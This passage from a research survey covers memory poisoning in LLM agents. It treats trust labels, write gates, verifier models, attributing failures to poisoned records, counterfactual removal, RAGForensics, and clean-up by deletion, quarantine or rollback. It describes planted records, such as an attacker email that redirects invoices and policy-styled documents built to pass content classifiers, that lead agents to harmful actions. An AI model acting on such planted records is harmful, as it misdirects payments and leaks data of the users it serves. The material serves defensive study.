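Many real records don't build on earlier ones, which slows the spread. But a session can retrieve several records at once. If 10% of a store is untrusted and an agent retrieves five records at random, all five are trusted only 59% of the time.

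Over-labelling does little harm to answers if untrusted records can still inform them, but it matters more for actions. An office assistant that reads email all day would have to ask its user before nearly every payment or message, and a user who approves dozens of harmless requests may well approve an attacker's request too.

Finer labels can let a gate block an attacker's values while refusing fewer legitimate actions. Ouyang and Hou compared two kinds of gate on 13 legitimate actions, such as bank transfers and emails, where the context mixed trusted and untrusted text. A gate that labelled the context as a whole refused all 13. One that checked the origin of each parameter allowed 9, some of them after replacing a value, and kept out the attacker's value in all 13 cases.

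### Ways to restore trust

The most direct way to raise a record's label is to ask the user, who knows where the invoices should go. This works only if the request shows that the address came from an outside email. The approval must also cover only what the user was asked. If the user agrees to one payment and the assistant saves a standing preference, the attacker gains a standing approval that the user never gave.

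A system can instead replace the untrusted value with one from a trusted source, such as the address in the client's contract. MemLineage did this in the AgentDojo tests and completed five of the six tasks, compared with two for the undefended agent. However, the trusted values came from the benchmark's correct answers, which stood in for sources such as a bank's invoice records. A real assistant would need access to such records, kept up to date. If a client moves and announces it by email before the records are updated, an automatic replacement sends the invoice to the old address.

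Agreement between sources can also justify more trust. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, combine the confidence c of each source as

C = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − cₙ).

Three sources with a confidence of 0.9 each give a combined confidence of 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999. The formula requires the sources to be independent, and an agent's own notes often aren't. The notes about the March, April and May invoices all go back to one email, although they look like three confirmations of the attacker's address. With a complete record of each note's parents, the system could detect this and count the notes as one source. Zahn and Chana tested the formula only in a simulation.

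The last option is to have a model check whether a record follows from trusted evidence. This requires neither the user nor a second source, but current models are poor at it.

### False records from trusted sources

An integrity label describes a record's origin, and a record with a trusted origin can still be false. In one of Liu and Zhao's examples, a user said she hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, that she had a supportive social network. The saved memory said she was actively building the academy with that network's support. All the material came from the user, so the basic rule would label the memory as trusted.

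Liu and Zhao had three models each decide which of 391 memories to admit to the store. Of these memories, 313 followed from the conversation and 78 did not. The table shows how many of the 78 each model admitted.

| Verifier | With the cited passages | With more of the conversation | With more of the conversation and a check of each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 85% | 81% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67% | 77% | 59% |
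| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 90% | 88% |

The models accepted most of the memories they saw, including 84% to 97% of the supported ones. Without any check, 20% of the saved memories would have been unsupported. The most detailed check would have reduced that only to between 14% and 18%.

Extra evidence helped the models recognise valid memories whose citations were incomplete, but it made two of the three models more likely to accept unsupported ones. In a separate set of controlled examples, each memory combined several plausible facts from different parts of a conversation into a claim the conversation didn't support. Qwen caught about one in ten of these. An attacker relies on the same weakness when they plant several records that are harmful only in combination.

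Asking for more checks can also backfire by making models reject valid memories. When Liu and Zhao added four more points to verify, all of them true, the share of valid memories that Gemma accepted fell from 93% to 3%. Llama's share fell from 97% to 36%, while Qwen's hardly changed.

Repeated rewriting also distorts records that began with good sources. After four rounds, 70% of Gemma's memories and 91% of Qwen's had altered the time of an event, up from 8% and 7% at the first extraction. Even more had altered whether the event was planned, uncertain or done. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase. Models produced most of the study's reference labels, though human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample.

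None of these errors involved an attacker, and neither did Zahn and Chana's March 2026 test of a write gate, which chooses what to save largely by source. The gate scores each new fact on its source's reputation and reliability, and on how much the fact differs from what is already stored. Facts that score below a threshold go to an archive that the agent doesn't normally search.

The first test mixed 10 correct facts with 40 false ones. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 13% of questions correctly when the store held all of them and 100% when the gate had selected the contents. A test on made-up drug data, which the model couldn't have learned in training, used eight false facts for every true one. Accuracy was 32% without the gate, 80% when the facts were filtered after retrieval instead, and 97% with the gate.

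The gate did well partly because the correct facts came from sources marked as reputable and the false ones didn't. Zahn and Chana argue that the gate doesn't depend on this marking, since accuracy on Wikipedia facts fell only from 97.8% to 96.4% when they removed the reliability label. But the gate still had the reputation score, which also describes the source. In an earlier test, a gate that used only novelty reached 58%. Novelty could help an attacker, because a false preference on a subject the store doesn't cover gets a high novelty score.

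Zahn and Chana then made some of the verified sources wrong without changing their reputation:

| Verified sources with wrong facts | Accuracy with the gate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 5% | 78% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 20% | 52% |
| 30% | 30% |

Each figure averages five runs of ten questions, and the 78% has a standard deviation of 16 points, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Even with 30% of the verified sources wrong, the gate did better than saving everything, which never exceeded 6% accuracy.

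An attacker who chooses which trusted source to compromise and which fact to change could do more damage than this kind of noise. If the false invoice address came from a hijacked account at the client's billing office, the email could be labeled as trusted, and every record derived from it would inherit that label.

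## Finding the record that caused the harm and removing its copies

Suppose in session 20 the client complains that its invoices never arrived. The logs show that the office assistant read its notes, wrote an email and sent it to the wrong address. No filter flagged the email. The user might reasonably blame the model and switch to another one, which would read the same notes and send the next invoice to the same address.

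### When the logs point to the model

Ahad and colleagues call this mistake the misattribution gap. They tested for it on 64 failures that their policy-styled documents had caused, using three log-based methods from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark for tracing failures in teams of agents.

| How the method works through the log | Blamed the memory | Blamed the model | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
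| By repeated halving | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

According to the abstract, the attribution system identified the model as the cause in all 64 cases, but this is true of only one method. Ahad and colleagues argue that an organisation with an undecided result would retrain the model anyway, though it might equally check the store.

The test included no failures that a model itself had caused. A method that gives the same verdict 64 times might give it for any failure, so the test doesn't show whether the method can tell the two causes apart. The 53.5% accuracy on ordinary failures is also a poor comparison, because Who&When tests whether a method can identify which agent caused a failure and at what point.

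Ahad and colleagues also offer a theorem about misaligned models, here meaning models whose training has made them break the rules. According to the theorem, any series of session logs from an agent with a poisoned store could also have come from a misaligned model with a clean store. The theorem assumes an auditor who sees the logs but doesn't vary the store.

Their proof is convincing only for an auditor who looks at nothing beyond outputs and classifier verdicts. Their argument is that replacing the poisoned document with harmless filler would make no revealing difference in the log, because the document reads like policy and every classifier passed it. But the log in the proof includes the retrieved text, so an auditor could read the document and ask where it came from. The agents' written reasoning, which usually cited the document, would be another clue.

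An auditor who can change the store has a direct way to separate the causes:

| Cause of the wrong address | With the current store | Without the false preference |
|---|---|---|
| The poisoned record | Invoice goes to the attacker | Invoice goes to the billing office |
| The model itself | Invoice goes to the attacker | Invoice still goes to the attacker |

### Removing one record and running the task again

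Counterfactual testing applies this comparison to one record after another. If H(M) is the share of runs that end in harm with store M, the effect of record m is

H(M) − H(M ∖ {m}),

where M ∖ {m} is the store without that record. The version by Ahad and colleagues works as follows:

1. Run the task three times with the full store. If fewer than two runs show the harm, stop, because there is no stable effect to explain.
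2. Sort the records by how often the agents retrieve them.
3. Remove the first record and run the task three more times.
4. If the harm no longer appears in at least two of the three runs, name that record as the cause. Otherwise, put it back and remove the next one.

They tested the procedure on 25 attacks and 14 benign cases. The harm didn't recur in one attack, leaving 24 informative ones. The procedure identified the planted document in 21 of these (87.5%) and raised no false alarms in the benign cases. All three misses involved health records and gpt-oss-20b, which kept including patient identifiers after the document was removed. Earlier outputs in the store may be the cause, as in the test of origin labels.

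Finding no false alarms in 14 cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 19%. The procedure also names a record only after reproducing some harm, so a benign case without harm ends at the first step. Failures caused by the model rather than by a record would be a harder test.

The published result is also the last of six runs, and the researchers changed the number of trials or the cases between runs. In every run, the procedure identified 19 to 21 of the 25 attacks and raised at most one false alarm, so the changes made only a modest difference.

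If the cause is the jth record removed, the procedure needs 3(1 + j) runs, or 6 if the planted document is removed first. With 90 ordinary documents and the planted one, the worst case is 3 × 92 = 276 runs, each involving three agents. Testing only the records that the agents retrieved would reduce the worst case to 30 runs, because three agents with three records each retrieve at most nine different records.

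Three runs per removal may not be enough when the harm is intermittent. Suppose it occurs in 70% of runs, and removing an innocent record makes no difference. The chance that at most one of three runs shows the harm is

0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² ≈ 0.22,

so the procedure would wrongly blame that record 22% of the time. If it tested ten innocent records before reaching the real cause, it would blame one of them with a probability of about 91%. For harm that occurs in 95% of runs, the figure is 7%.

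A placebo helps separate a real effect from chance. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which changes an agent's actions instead of its records, compares each change with a rerun that repeats the original action at the same step. For a store, the placebo would be to rerun the task with nothing removed, as many times as it is rerun without the record. Before changing anything, *ReplayRCA* also checks that its replay reproduces every earlier observation exactly, which is harder with live web pages and mailboxes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticises earlier work for not reporting how closely replays match the original runs.

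Reruns also need a copy of the environment that can't act on the outside world. Otherwise, each test of the invoice assistant could send the attacker another invoice.

### RAGForensics

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a system that starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It retrieves the top k records for the question and asks a language model whether each one promotes the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. It sets aside the records that do and repeats the retrieval until it has found k records that don't.

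RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the texts correctly in tests on three public question-answering datasets, with three kinds of attack and five planted texts per question. It missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned texts and flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. Results on Natural Questions stayed about the same with up to 40 planted texts per question. When attackers adapted, for example by including the correct answer in the poisoned text, RAGForensics missed at most 4.7% of the poisoned texts.

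In the test by Ahad and colleagues, however, RAGForensics identified none of the planted documents. They attribute this to the documents being designed to pass content classifiers. That explanation doesn't fit well, because RAGForensics checks whether a text promotes the reported output, not whether it looks malicious. A policy that tells agents to include customer numbers does promote a report containing them. The task may explain the difference, since RAGForensics is designed for a question with one wrong answer and the agents were writing reports. Zhang, Liu and colleagues say their method can't trace attacks that aim for arbitrary errors instead of a chosen answer.

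RAGForensics could work well in the invoice case, because the false preference and the notes derived from it all support the wrong address. But the method relies on the user's report being right, so if somebody reports a correct address as wrong, it will flag the correct records.

After removing the flagged texts, RAGForensics runs the query again. If the same wrong answer comes back, it rules out poisoning as the cause. This counterfactual test removes the whole flagged set at once, so it works even when the set contains duplicates.

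### When two copies are each enough

Removing one record at a time fails when two copies can each cause the harm. Suppose the store contains the false preference and a note that the March invoice went to the attacker's address. The assistant will use that address if it reads either one.

| Removed | Poison still in the store | Where the next invoice goes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both records | The attacker |
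| The false preference | The March note | The attacker |
| The March note | The false preference | The attacker |
| Both | None | The billing office |

Each record therefore has a measured effect of zero, the case that gives a negative interaction in *MemPoison*.

Finding the copies by removal means testing sets of records. With n candidates and c copies that are each enough, a search through every set of up to c records takes

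C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, c)

tests, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j records from n. For 20 candidates:

| Copies | Sets to test at worst | Runs, at three per set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 210 | 630 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 4,050 |
| 5 | 21,699 | 65,097 |

If the number of copies is unknown, the search could cover all 2²⁰ − 1 sets, just over a million. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge this exponential worst case and suggest testing the most likely combinations first.

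Investigators can also remove all 20 candidates at once. If that stops the harm but no single removal does, the store probably holds more than one sufficient cause. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in teams of agents, similarly compares the harm that disappears when investigators suppress all the agents together with what disappears when they suppress one at a time.

The auditor can then remove all the candidates and add each one back by itself. This takes only 20 tests and finds every record that can cause the harm alone. It misses fragments that cause harm only in combination, but removing records one at a time can find those, because the harm stops when any necessary fragment is missing. Neither method would find an attack that stores two copies of each fragment.

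*MemAudit* (2026) combines evidence from many harmful events. For each event, it removes one candidate record at a time, repeats the retrieval and generates a new output. It then ranks the candidates across all events and removes the top ones together. This can expose duplicates that different requests retrieve separately, such as a March note that appears in one session and an April note in another. If the same two copies always appear together, their scores could still be zero, because removing one leaves the other in place.

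Derivation records, which list each record's parents, would narrow the search further. Suppose the 20 candidates go back to four outside sources. An auditor could remove everything derived from one source at a time, which takes four tests, or 12 runs, however many copies each source has produced. This depends on complete lists of parents. If the March note doesn't list the false preference as a parent, the note stays in the store and the harm continues.

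### Saved conclusions from a revoked fact

Cleaning up only the original record can leave in place the conclusions the agent drew from it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung measured this in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (September 2026), with no attacker involved. They gave five memory systems an organisation's old policy and its replacement. Some of the systems use soft revocation, which marks an outdated fact as invalid but keeps it in the store.

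Graphiti returned the revoked policy by default, and Mem0 did so after a change to one setting. Both ranked it above its replacement in all nine scenarios. In 43% of trials across nine models, agents took the unsafe action that the old policy allowed. A filter that withheld records marked as revoked cut this to zero in 1,620 trials.

The filter worked less well once agents had saved their decisions. Using Graphiti, Shen and colleagues took the 714 runs in which a first agent had acted unsafely and its decision had been saved, either as an explicit record (the direct method) or through Graphiti's ordinary saving process (the natural method). New agents then made decisions on three related tasks. The table shows how often they chose the unsafe action.

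| How the decision was saved | Retrieval | Later step 1 | Later step 2 | Later step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Default | 98.0% | 95.8% | 96.3% |
| Direct | Revoked records withheld | 71.6% | 79.5% | 83.1% |
| Natural | Default | 81.8% | 85.5% | 82.9% |
| Natural | Revoked records withheld | 7.5% | 7.8% | 12.8% |

With direct saving, the filter removed the revoked policy but not the agent's note, which the store treated as current. The high rates under default retrieval are less informative because the revoked policy was still available and the researchers had selected runs in which the policy had already misled an agent.

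The results were much less alarming with the natural method, in which Graphiti stored only 43 of 358 decisions (12%) and marked 21 of those as superseded, leaving 22 active notes. Of the 22 runs with an active note, 19 were unsafe at the first later step, even with the filter on. At the third step, 46 runs were unsafe, so at least 24 of them had no active note from the first agent. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the change of task. The filter's earlier rate of zero was measured on the original questions, so it isn't an exact baseline for these later ones.

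Having a second agent check the decision offers little protection if both agents use the same store. In a separate test with default retrieval, a reviewer received its own question about the policy and never saw the first agent's proposal. When the first agent had acted unsafely, the reviewer chose the same action 96% of the time. Without the first agent's saved note, it still did so 82% of the time, because its own search returned the revoked policy.

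### What a clean-up has to cover

Deleting the false preference would leave most of the damage from the invoice email in place:

| What remains | In the invoice example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Derived records | Notes that the March and April invoices went to the attacker | Follow the derivation links and search for the address |
| Summaries and merged notes | A correct note about the billing office, with the attacker's address added | Restore the correct part |
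| Current work | A half-finished plan for the May invoice | End the session or rebuild it without the false claim |
| Other copies | Search indexes, logs and notes in other agents' stores | Correct each copy the agents can read |
| Past actions | Invoices already sent | Warn the client and send the invoices again |

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes similar remnants in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, saved lessons and shared stores. In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues note that a rollback can be complete only for the derived records that somebody has found. A clean-up may therefore have missed some derived records even if it reports success.

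*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) tested whether agents in a running session would forget private information after somebody deleted the stored record. On three sets of agent tasks, deletion did not change the leakage rate, which was between 86% and 100%. The information survived in summaries, plans and cached model state. These tests measured leaks, not poisoning, but a false address could survive in the same places.

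The proposed remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the agent read the information and replay the later steps without it. The aim is to reach the state an identical agent would have reached without seeing the information. If the histories of the two agents first differ at step τ and the real agent is now at step T, the replay takes T − τ + 1 steps. An agent at step 50 whose history diverged at step 40 would replay 11 steps.

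### Deletion, quarantine and rollback

Deletion permanently removes selected records. Quarantine keeps them but stops the agent from retrieving them, and rollback restores the store to an earlier state.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, measured how well agents could repair their own memory. They poisoned agents through ordinary tasks in 310 cases, using 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. When the poison had entered the store, they asked the agent to clean up its memory without identifying the bad record. On average, agents removed the poison in 86.3% of cases but kept all the required benign memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%, so in about 30% of cases they removed the poison but also lost at least one required memory.

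The results depended heavily on the combination. With the memory system A-MEM, agents running on OpenClaw found the harmful record and removed its copies in 88% to 93% of cases, compared with 21% to 49% on Hermes. Each case ran only once per combination, and another model judged the repairs, but these differences are too large to be mainly due to chance.

Deletion is hardest when poison and useful information share a record, as in the merged note about the billing office. *memorywire* (2026) tested recovery on 30 poisoned records and found that no automatic method short of wiping the store removed instructions embedded in otherwise legitimate memories. Its own tool quarantines such records for a person to review. The test scores recovery as

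RC = 2ER × UR / (ER + UR) × RR,

where ER is the share of poison removed, UR the share of useful memory kept and RR the resistance to the poison returning. If a method removes 90% of the poison, keeps 60% of the useful memory and has a resistance of 0.8, it scores 0.72 × 0.8 ≈ 0.58. Doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero. Content detectors scored 0.036, because they look for signs of injection and the test used plausible false facts. Provenance and rollback worked better, though this was a small test of the project's own tool.

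Quarantine preserves the evidence. Deleting the false preference first makes it harder to trace the notes derived from it. However, correct information in a quarantined record is unavailable until somebody reviews the record. Quarantine also works only if every search excludes quarantined records, and Shen and colleagues found that Graphiti by default returned records it had marked as revoked. Zep, which is built on the same engine, returned revoked records without showing their status, so an application couldn't filter them out.

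A full rollback removes derived records without having to identify them, but it also discards everything useful the agent has learned since the poisoning. If the email arrived in session 3 and the user notices in session 20, the operator has to return the store to its state after session 2. If the agent saves five clean records per session, the rollback deletes about 90 of them. The operator also needs a snapshot from before the first poisoned write, which may not exist if the record lay dormant for months.

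A selective rollback could lose much less. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) uses recorded dependencies to find the affected steps and reruns only those, in their original order. Each step reads from the repaired store, and the system saves a new record only if the repaired history still justifies it. For the invoice assistant, this would redo the invoice sessions and leave the travel bookings alone. If some dependencies weren't recorded, some poisoned records would remain. A rerun can also issue new tool calls, so someone has to decide whether it may send the invoices again.

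Few systems offer rollback. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and it found no report of how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. *MemSecBench* has since measured the success of selective repair, but not of restoring snapshots.

None of these methods removes the original email from the user's inbox, so the assistant can save the same false preference the next time it summarises the mail, unless somebody deletes the message or the software is prevented from saving user preferences from outside mail.
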